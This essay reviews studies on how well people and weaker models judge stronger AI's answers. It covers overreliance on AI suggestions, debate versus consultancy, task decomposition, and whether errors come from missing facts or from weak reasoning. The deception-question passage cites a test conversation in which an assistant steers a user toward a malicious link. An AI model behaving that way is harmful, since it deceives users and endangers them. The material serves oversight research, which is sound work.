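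Language models tend to be better at checking answers than at producing them, at least on some tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave models programming problems and logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but correctly classified 76% to 91% of the proposed solutions as right or wrong. Those solutions came from the same models, so approving all of them would have scored about 60% to 74%, and the improvement over that came from checking.

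### Why accuracy is not enough

An evaluator's overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Someone who approved all of GPT-5-mini's GPQA Diamond answers without reading them would be right 68.2% of the time, twice the original non-experts' score on GPQA.

Two evaluators with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. An evaluator who approves every answer judges 80 of them correctly but catches no errors. Another evaluator catches 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects 10 of the 80 right ones, and so judges 80 correctly too.

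For this reason, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure people's accuracy separately where the AI is right and where it is wrong. If H = 1 means that the person is right and A = 1 that the AI is right, the two rates are

q₁ = P(H = 1 | A = 1) and q₀ = P(H = 1 | A = 0)

An evaluator's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, weighted by how often the AI is right. Help from an AI can therefore raise overall accuracy while lowering q₀, the rate at which the evaluator catches the AI's errors.

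An answering experiment can estimate q₀ only for people who haven't seen the AI's answer. It doesn't measure whether they would still be right after reading it.

### Two suggestions from an unsure model

Xu and colleagues tested this on the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had the least confidence, and reported results on 122 of them. Some people answered without the model's help. Another 46 first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Both groups could search the web.

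| | Questions | People alone | People shown two suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to just above the AI's own 37.7%, but people with suggestions often gave different answers from the AI. On average, they gave wrong answers to about 18 of the 46 questions it had got right, and right answers to about 19 of the 76 it had got wrong.

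The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, meaning that people accept the AI's suggestions too readily to benefit when it is wrong. The pattern fits that interpretation, but the evidence that the two gains differ is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the difference is about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14.

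Catching errors also doesn't account for all of the smaller gain. The table divides the questions by whether the AI's most frequent answer was right, but one of the two suggestions could be right even when that answer was wrong. On questions where the most frequent answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time. More than half of their right answers on these questions therefore came from adopting a correct suggestion.

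Majority voting shrinks the overall benefit of the suggestions. The majority was right on 43 of the 122 questions without suggestions and on 47 with them, a gain of about three percentage points, compared with ten without voting. People who rely on the same source repeat its errors, as in the 2022 sandwiching experiment.

On 20 questions from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people answer by searching, individuals' accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7% with suggestions, but the majority vote's accuracy fell from 45% to 30%. Without suggestions, wrong answers could vary so much that just two people with the right answer could win the vote. A tempting wrong suggestion can lead people to the same wrong answer, which can then outvote the right one.

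### Did people lack the facts, or not look?

An evaluator who approves a wrong answer may lack the fact that would expose it, or may never have checked. Xu and colleagues found that on eight of the 30 low-confidence questions from FACTS Search, both suggestions were wrong and the assisted majority gave a wrong answer, although the unassisted majority had found the right one. People from the same pool could therefore find the facts needed for those eight. Reading through the questions where suggestions did harm, the researchers noticed that many were tedious and that people seemed to use a suggestion as a shortcut instead of working out the answer. But eight questions is a small number, and the effect of voting could account for some of the difference.

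Shi and colleagues provide much more data, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks include spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence, so they could not see which one it rated highest. Overall, majority-vote accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without the candidates to 61.7% with them. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

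A lack of facts can't easily explain that fall. People working alone knew or could find enough to answer 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and seeing Sonnet's candidates doesn't take knowledge away. With candidates, people missed 79.4% of Sonnet's errors. About 16 of those points, or a fifth of the misses, are errors that a group without candidates would have avoided. The other four-fifths could be due to missing facts, weak reasoning or lack of effort, since people also failed on those questions when working alone.

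Unsafe plans are an especially clear case because recognising one takes little specialist knowledge. People judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly when working alone, and 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates.

The estimate of a fifth depends on the groups being alike, and Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned people at random. They ran the conditions as separate studies and warn that the help may not have caused the differences. On factual questions, Sonnet also wrote the candidates without web search, while the version the researchers scored could search. People may therefore have seen worse advice than Sonnet's score suggests.

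Where the model was wrong, the candidates did harm in this larger study, while the suggestions in Xu and colleagues' experiment seemed to do slightly more good than harm. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues used only questions on which the model was unsure, whereas Shi and colleagues also included questions on which it was confidently wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people working alone got just 19.3% right where the model was wrong, so their accuracy could not fall much, and the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

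Their participants weren't good at using a correct second suggestion, however. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deceptive models, and 16% of the time on a set about which reply a user would prefer. Picking at random would have done better. The candidates appeared in random order without Sonnet's ranking, so people can't simply have deferred to its first choice. The wrong candidate and its explanation must have looked more convincing to them, which led them to the same mistake as Sonnet. They had the right answer in front of them and preferred another, which is different from failing to look.

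The kind of help people get affects how many errors they catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using a whole PDF, passages retrieved by a search tool, or explanations written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking quicker, but explanations also made people rely more on the answers and spot fewer of the wrong ones. Passages were the better compromise for simple checks, while the whole PDF may be better for complex ones.

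Quoted evidence was also the safer form of help for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, because it did no harm even where the AI was wrong. When people with this evidence judged the sentences the AI was least confident about and the AI judged the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In both studies, people could read the source of the facts for themselves.

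### Splitting the question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried helping with the reasoning. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave a person the ones it was less than 80% sure of. It then combined all the answers into one. People could change any of the model's answers but had to answer only about one subtask in five.

The table shows how many questions each method got right. The figures for people are majority votes.

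| Questions | Number | People alone | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

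Subtasks helped most clearly when each one was a fact to look up. On FACTS Search, people handled about half of the subtasks, and the combined answers beat both people alone and the AI alone. The model had already worked out the chain of lookups, so a person only had to find each fact. Subtasks helped in a similar way with the two questions answered correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, by giving people a place to start searching. One question was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, and the other was about angles that affect the permeability of textiles.

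This suggests that the hard part of such questions is often working out which facts to look for and how they connect. But the difference is two questions on each set, so it could easily be chance.

The gain on QuALITY is little evidence about people, because the model gave them almost none of the subtasks. The result is in effect the model's own answer, and its score matches the score of the model alone.

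On GPQA, the number of correct answers fell from six to one. The people who got six right came from the same pool, so the fall can't be due to gaps in people's knowledge, which is the explanation Xu and colleagues give. The model also answered nearly four-fifths of the GPQA subtasks. On some questions it answered every subtask with 90% to 100% confidence, without human input, and was still wrong. The only question answered correctly was one in organic chemistry that already consisted of a sequence of steps. Many of the others required satisfying several constraints at once, such as fitting a molecule's structure to both its spectrum and its symmetry.

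The deception questions failed for a different reason. Each asked whether the AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, but the combined answers were wrong on all 17. In one conversation, an assistant discussing gardening was trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none asked about the assistant's behaviour. The method had created a relevance failure, because someone who noticed the link had no subtask in which to mention it.

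People still tend to defer to the model when the task is split up better. Shi and colleagues told the model to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it, and they let people review the final answer. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where the model, in this case Google's Gemini, was wrong. The model had usually filled in the subtasks already. In 86.5% of sessions on one set of questions about different cultures, it left nothing blank for the person to answer.

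### One adviser or two opponents

The participants in these studies could often have looked up what the AI told them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked subjects that most people know little about and told participants not to consult any outside source. These judges had to choose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules or supercomputers.

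Judges first chose a statement and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for each statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single statement, and the judge could ask it questions. That statement was true in some sessions and false in others. Finally, judges chose again.

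The judges had only the arguments and whatever they already knew. No text was hidden from them, unlike in earlier debates by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
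| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4% | 73.4% |

The study has 507 human judgments from five experiments, but the main comparison uses 172 of them. Debate improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but consultancy didn't.

The debate group's starting score of 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, for example that no one has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and they wrote each false statement to fit that belief. Judges who held the false belief were therefore inclined toward the wrong answer and chose the true statement only 20% of the time, while those with the true belief chose it 61.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues intended the judges as a whole to start at around 50%, and across all the experiments they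 started at 48.5%, though the debate group happened to start lower.

That low starting score makes the result look stronger than it is. Corrected for guessing, the debate group's score rose from −0.17 to 0.15, so the judges went from being misled to doing slightly better than chance. With 92 judges, the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly different from 50% or from the consultancy group's 48.8%.

In two other experiments, more judges read debates before discussing them with other people or with models. Including their answers from before the discussion brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these, 58 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 switched the other way. This gain of about ten points is very unlikely to be chance, and it is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate here than 16 points.

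Debate mostly changed the minds of judges who had been wrong, while consultancy changed minds no more often towards the truth than away from it. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges in the main group who had been wrong switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who had been right (11%). After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched (41%), as did 18 of the 41 who had been right (44%).

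The consultancy judges had plenty of information, because they could question a model that knew far more about the subject than they did. But they couldn't check its claims, and like the participants in the 2022 experiment, they could easily mistake a confident false claim for a true one. The facts the model supplied therefore did little to improve the judges' accuracy, although they made the judges much more confident.

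In a debate, an opponent challenges each claim, which gives a judge something to compare. One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement argued that the United States had banned such flights, and named Concorde, the year it entered service and the agency responsible for the ban. The opponent replied that no one could ban something that didn't exist. Many judges must have heard of Concorde without thinking of it when they made their first choice. For them, the debate made a fact they already knew seem relevant, rather than supplying a new one. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could still notice that only one side gave names and dates.

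Facts that people can't verify seem to help little until someone contests them. But judges may have done better with debate simply because they always heard the case for the true statement, while a consultant sometimes argues only for the false one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show judges both cases, written by advisers who never respond to each other. If those judges improved as much as the debate group, the challenge itself would add nothing.

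Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% afterwards, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most of the other models without an induced belief didn't gain significantly. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and these models probably knew most of the facts already. That would fit the human result, although people and models differ in many other ways.

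The human results have limits too. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. One general claim they counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, is debatable. The questions were also simple in structure and were difficult because their content was unfamiliar. They tested whether judges can sort true claims from false ones, but hardly tested whether judges can follow a long argument.

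### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied nearly the opposite case. They used language models to judge solutions to programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge is given the whole problem and the proposed solution. It needs few outside facts beyond knowing how to program, so approving a wrong solution is mostly a failure to reason or to check.

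In their version of consultancy, a stronger model solves the problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic, which is another copy of the same model, also reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Unlike Carro and colleagues' debaters, neither has to defend a position the researchers assigned.

The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions the judge identifies with how often the judge is correct when it gives that label. A judge that approved everything could have high accuracy if most solutions were right, but it would score zero on the wrong solutions, which would lower its macro-F1.

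A critic raised the score in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains were 14.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and 14.0 for a pair of Qwen models on programming (7.3 with a simpler prompt). In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

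Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better at this than the judge working from the solution alone. The judges in these pairings also mostly stopped checking when there was a critic. In the transcripts that the researchers reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, compared with 16% to 31% with a critic. With a critic, it mostly summarised each side's arguments.

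Missing facts can't explain that drop in checking, because the judge still had the problem and the solution in front of it. The judge was also able to check, since it did so more often without a critic. But its score stayed about the same, so either the checks it gave up added little or the critic's opinion made up for them.

The study can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because it has only five pairings, and the three that benefited met both conditions while the other two met neither. Those three were also the most capable pairings, so general ability might also explain the split.

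Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't close the gap. The useful part was a specific objection, such as an input that would make the program fail.

This kind of objection lets a judge assess answers it could not have produced. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. But when the critic pointed to a part of the proposed grid that didn't fit the examples, the judge could check that part without finding the rule.

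## Supplying the facts and counting the errors that remain

None of the experiments with people cleanly tested what happens when evaluators get the missing facts. The biology trial that supplied the relevant paper came close, but it gave the paper to everyone, so there was no group without it to compare against. Researchers have run clean tests of this kind on language models.

### A list of facts from a stronger model

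Li and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). A much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, first wrote out its reasoning on each question. The researchers then gave it back this reasoning and told it to list every fact, definition or mechanism it had used, each as a general sentence without the details of the case. Each small model answered the question with this list and, for comparison, with a list extracted from its own reasoning.

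To vary reasoning ability as well, they trained versions of both models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics and science. The two kinds of help give four scores for each model on GPQA:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning training, own facts | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1's facts | 54.5% | 54.7% |

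Supplying facts from DeepSeek-R1 alone raises Qwen's score by 13.0 points, and reasoning training alone raises it by 6.6. The two gains add up to about 19.5, close to the 20.2 gained from both together. For Llama the separate gains are 14.5 and 10.4, which add up to 24.9, and the joint gain is 25.7. The order in which facts and reasoning training are added therefore hardly matters for these models. Facts add 13.0 points to Qwen's score if they come first and 13.7 if they come last, whereas in the codeine example their contribution ranged from 45 to 80.

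The number of errors fixed by supplying facts and the number fixed by helping with reasoning can add up to the number fixed by doing both, even if some errors don't have a single cause. Errors that either kind of help would fix are counted twice, which can offset the errors that need both kinds and so are missed by the separate counts.

Even with both kinds of help, the models miss about 45% of the questions. The facts alone removed only about a fifth of each model's original errors. The remaining errors can't all be attributed to reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 gets some of these questions wrong itself, and its list of facts may then leave out one that the question needs.

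The relative benefit of reasoning training and supplied facts also varies with the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reasoning training raised Llama's score by 16.1 points and supplying the facts raised it by 12.8. Doing both raised it by 25.0, less than the sum of the two gains, so either one alone would have fixed some of the errors.

Which model writes the list also matters. Li and colleagues repeated the GPQA test using two other models to extract the facts from the same reasoning. The table shows the gain in percentage points from each kind of help alone.

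| Model that wrote the lists | Qwen, facts | Qwen, training | Llama, facts | Llama, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.0 | 6.6 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.5 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

Supplying facts helps whichever model writes the list, as Li and colleagues emphasise. But facts help clearly more than reasoning training only when DeepSeek-R1 writes the list. With Qwen3's lists the two help almost equally, and with Gemini's lists Llama gained slightly more from the training than from the facts.

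### Did the lists give the answers away?

Li and colleagues inspected lists from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that exposed the final answer.

The study's own published example is less reassuring. The question describes a treatment that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures plays no part in it. One option is the R-loop, a structure in which RNA pairs with DNA. DeepSeek-R1's list includes the statement that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", the process the treatment alters. This is a general fact, but it nearly gives the answer. The list describes a second option in similar words, so a model could narrow the four options to these two with hardly any reasoning. The list from Qwen's own reasoning goes further and includes the conclusion that the treatment "does not involve R-loops".

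*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much a model has to transform information before using it, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. By that standard, the sentence about R-loops turns a question that needed some inference into one that needs almost none.

Li and colleagues also gave each model the list extracted from its own reasoning, and the scores barely changed. Qwen went from 35.3% to 34.2% and Llama from 28.1% to 29.1%. This suggests that the extractor wasn't adding knowledge of its own. But this test wouldn't reveal whether conclusions had leaked into the lists, because a model that reads its own conclusion tends to give the same answer.

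Li and colleagues also mixed the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The researchers take the remaining gains as evidence that the lists supply general knowledge, not steps towards a particular answer. However, the check can't rule out leaked answers, because a leaked answer would still be on the longer list. Some of the original gain probably came from singling out the relevant facts, although the extra facts may also have distracted the model.

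Leaks are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. If the lists usually gave away the answer, models that read them would not still miss 45% of the questions.

### Facts that a model has but does not bring up

Li and colleagues investigated whether models already had the facts that helped them, using versions of Qwen and Llama trained only on mathematics. These versions did better than the originals on science questions, but they may have either learned new facts or become better at using the ones they already had.

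The researchers extracted facts from the maths-trained models' reasoning and turned them into multiple-choice quizzes. On the facts for GPQA, the original Qwen got 72% right and the original Llama 71%, about the same as the maths-trained versions (73% and 69%). The maths training had evidently not taught the models these facts.

Yet the original models benefited from seeing these facts. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's score rose from 59.0% to 63.7% and Llama's from 47.7% to 53.9%, somewhat more than half the gain from mathematics training. On GPQA, the gains were only 2.7 and 0.6 points, little more than the variation caused by reordering the facts. Reasoning training therefore seems to work partly by helping a model bring up relevant facts it already has, which probably accounts for some of the gain from "reasoning training" in the GPQA table.

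These quizzes covered facts from the maths-trained models, not from DeepSeek-R1's lists, so they don't show how much of the 13-point gain from those lists came from new facts. They were also multiple-choice, which tests whether a model recognises a fact, and that is easier than recalling it in the middle of a problem.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured that difference using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which ask for it in reverse. For example, a model may know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club.

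GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended thinking they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but didn't directly know. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model must answer all four questions correctly, but models can recognise far more than they can recall.

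Much of what looks like a knowledge gap in a model may therefore be closer to a relevance failure.

### Why reviewers blamed reasoning for 90% of failures

Another result from Li and colleagues seems to point the opposite way. From 15,567 science questions, they selected 1,260 that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. They reviewed 80 of the failures themselves and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning. When GPT-4.1 classified the full set, the share was 91%.

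Selecting questions that a model fails at low effort but answers correctly at higher effort largely guarantees this result. If a model answers correctly after thinking for longer, it must normally have had the facts already. Suppose a model fails 100 questions at low effort, 50 because it lacks a fact and 50 because it reasons badly. If more effort corrects 2 of the first 50, by luck, and 20 of the others, then bad reasoning accounts for 20 of the 22 selected failures, or 91%, even though it caused only half of the original 100.

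Li and colleagues selected questions to test reasoning, which makes sense for their purpose, but the 90% figure can't be generalized to all failures. Even within the set, some failures that look like poor reasoning may be failures of recall, since Calderon and colleagues found that longer thinking also recovers facts.

Selecting questions in the opposite way gives a different result. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 124 questions that none of its eight models could answer, each requiring several linked facts. It attributes 51.6% of these failures to missing facts and another 25.8% to dates, populations and other exact numbers, many of which the models presumably also lacked. Questions that no model can answer are likely to depend on obscure facts, just as questions that can be answered with more effort are likely to depend on reasoning.

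### Supplying values and formulas in finance

*FinEval-KR* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 financial problems that each need one formula. The models first saw the problem alone, then with a list of the relevant variables and their values, and finally with the formula as well. To keep the prompts comparable, the researchers added irrelevant information when they withheld the variables or the formula.

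Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 72.4% when it was given the values, and to 85.9% when it was also given the formula. GPT-4o's rose from 64.5% to 80.5% and then 92.5%. Each model gained about 28 points in total, which removed 66% of Qwen2.5's errors and 79% of GPT-4o's, far more than DeepSeek-R1's lists removed on GPQA.

But more than half of the improvement came from listing the values, which were already in the problem or followed from it. One problem asks for the average yearly growth of an investment worth 50,000 yuan at the beginning of 2022 and 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025. It also gives a price-earnings ratio, a dividend yield and a measure of volatility, none of which is needed. A model that uses one of them has failed to pick out the relevant values, and the list corrects that error.

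The list also gives the period as exactly three years, which leads to the official answer of 10.24%. The real period is closer to three and a quarter years, which gives about 9.4%. A model that counted carefully would get this problem wrong without the list, because the supplied "knowledge" here is a simplifying assumption in the answer key.

In their main experiment, Dou and colleagues classify the errors of 18 models on 9,782 problems. A judge model that has the correct solution finds the first wrong step and identifies the missing knowledge. The tested model then tries again with this information. The researchers attribute the original error to a lack of knowledge if the model now succeeds or makes its first mistake at a later step, and to poor reasoning if it goes wrong at the same step.

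The published scores are enough to calculate the share of a model's errors that come from lack of knowledge. The "reasoning score" is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't fail for lack of knowledge. GPT-4o's accuracy is 0.685 and its reasoning score is 0.807, so it failed 1 − 0.685/0.807, or about 15%, of all questions for lack of knowledge, which is roughly half of its errors. The share is between 40% and 55% for all 18 models, from GPT-3.5, which answered 28% of the questions correctly, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 87.5% correctly.

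Dou and colleagues conclude instead that reasoning drives performance, because reasoning scores closely follow accuracy. But the number of correct answers is the numerator of the reasoning score, so the score would tend to rise and fall with accuracy anyway.

The method also probably overstates missing knowledge. In one example, a model uses an annual interest rate of 6% to calculate monthly payments, and the judge identifies the missing knowledge as the need to use a monthly rate. Supplying that fact would correct a careless slip just as well as a gap in knowledge. No comparison group of models tried again without help, so some second attempts may have succeeded by chance.

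### Failing with the facts in hand

The lists in these experiments could include facts that a model had already learned. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on every fact a problem required, then supplied only those the model got wrong. The study used 500 problems each in general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

| Model | Task | Correct without facts | Correct with missing facts |
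|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (1.7B) | General knowledge | 17.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | General knowledge | 49.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | General knowledge | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3 (1.7B) | Programming | 24.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Programming | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Mathematics | 94.0% | 98.7% |

The general knowledge problems require chains of facts, such as who a country's prime minister is, whom that person married and where the spouse was born. When given the facts they were missing, two of these models answered nearly all the problems. In programming, where the facts concern how to use particular functions, supplying the missing facts made almost no difference. Models already knew more of the programming facts, so there was less to supply, but they also failed after using the facts correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts correctly in 77.0% of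 the programming problems, yet nearly half of those solutions still didn't work.

Llama's result is harder to classify. The model improved by only 1.4 points when given the missing facts. Many of these facts contradict what a model learned in training, for example because the prime minister has changed. Feng and colleagues found that models often fail to use such facts in their reasoning. If a model relies on what it learned in training instead, its failure is more like rejecting the supplied fact than being unable to draw a conclusion from it.

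Too many facts can also undo the benefit. The researchers gave models the missing facts from 500 problems at once and counted answers that were both correct and faithful to the facts. Qwen-3 (1.7B) fell from 83.6% to 22.2% on general knowledge, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. For some models, then, a sheet containing every necessary fact helps only if someone first picks out the relevant ones.

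Larger models can also fail when they have everything they need. In *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,899 tasks whose answers depend on new material supplied with the question, such as the laws of an invented country. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the material. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The researchers found that models often ignored parts of the material, which would be a failure of attention as much as of reasoning.

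Evaluators often have to check an argument, and knowing the right answer may not be enough to do that. According to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), telling models the correct answer did not consistently help them find the faulty steps in a solution or write sound reasoning of their own.

### From small models to people

Qwen scored 34.2% on GPQA, almost exactly what the scientists from other fields scored with web access. That similarity alone doesn't show that better facts would remove about a fifth of the scientists' errors too.

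Some evidence supports using models in this way. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that models can rank test questions by difficulty much as people do, though the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), however, found that models tend to agree with one another about difficulty but differ from students, and that they can't suppress what they know when asked to imitate a weak student. The second problem doesn't affect Li and colleagues' experiment, since Qwen and Llama weren't imitating weak students.

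But people and models can find the same question hard for different reasons. Qwen has probably seen a great deal of organic chemistry and recognised most of the facts in the quiz, whereas a physicist may never have learned them. Supplied facts should therefore help the physicist more. The physicist is also likely to be better than a small model at following a long argument, and so should make fewer errors once the facts are available. However, a model can immediately use a sentence full of technical terms that a person may need weeks of study to understand. I expect facts to help people more than they helped Qwen, but only on questions where a page of facts gives them enough to work with.

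Open-book exams offer some evidence about people. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared second-year medical students who took an exam without resources in 2019 with those who took one at home with internet access in 2020. The average score rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on questions that tested recall, and from 70.4% to 84.4% on questions that required understanding or application. Errors fell by 58% on the recall questions and by 47% on the others, so looking things up helped almost as much with application as with recall.

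The two years had different students and mostly different questions, and nobody supervised the 2020 exam. The students were studying the subject, so they knew what to search for. *Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* made a similar comparison and found that online open-book exams helped fourth-year medical students but not fifth-year students, probably because the fourth-year questions were simpler and easier to look up.

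The closest experiment to giving people the facts and counting their remaining errors is about fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Accuracy was 59% for people who saw only the claims, 73% for those who also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and 74% for those who instead saw an explanation by ChatGPT. People who saw both the passages and the explanation did no better than those who saw the passages alone.

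So for these people, the two kinds of help overlapped instead of adding up as they did for Qwen and Llama on GPQA. But ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages, so they largely repeated the same facts. ChatGPT also gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and on those claims, people who saw the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages. The passages were also incomplete for about one claim in five. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would do with complete facts or with sound reasoning.

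### A four-way experiment on people

To find out, researchers could give non-experts an expert's fact sheet, a worked argument, both or neither. The difficulty is in writing an argument that doesn't also supply the facts. One solution is to work through each possibility without saying which is true. For the question about codeine and paroxetine, the materials might look like this:

| Condition | What the evaluator reads beside the AI's answer |
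|---|---|
| Neither | Unrelated text of similar length |
| Fact sheet | Codeine relieves pain mainly after the body converts it to morphine. CYP2D6 does the converting. Paroxetine blocks CYP2D6. Several true but irrelevant facts about both drugs. |
| Worked argument | If codeine itself relieves the pain and the enzyme removes it, blocking the enzyme strengthens the relief. If the enzyme turns codeine into the substance that relieves the pain, blocking it weakens the relief. |
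| Both | The fact sheet and the worked argument |

An evaluator who doesn't know what the enzyme does can't tell from the argument which possibility applies, but the argument would correct someone who knows the facts and tracks the wrong substance. The irrelevant facts make the sheet less of a hint. A second expert should still check it for any sentence that, like the one about R-loops, states or nearly states the conclusion.

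The participants should be scientists from other fields, like those who attempted GPQA. They should be paid according to their accuracy and have no access to the web or to a model. Each would judge a series of AI answers under all four conditions, with different questions in each. Half of the answers should be wrong, so that researchers can measure separately how often people catch errors and how often they reject correct answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also gave each participant a balanced set of correct and incorrect AI predictions.

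The experiment would need roughly 260 people answering 12 questions each. That would give about 3,100 judgments, or 780 in each condition. If accuracy is around 50% and the judgments are independent, this is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains. Measuring the same difference on wrong answers alone would take twice as many people.

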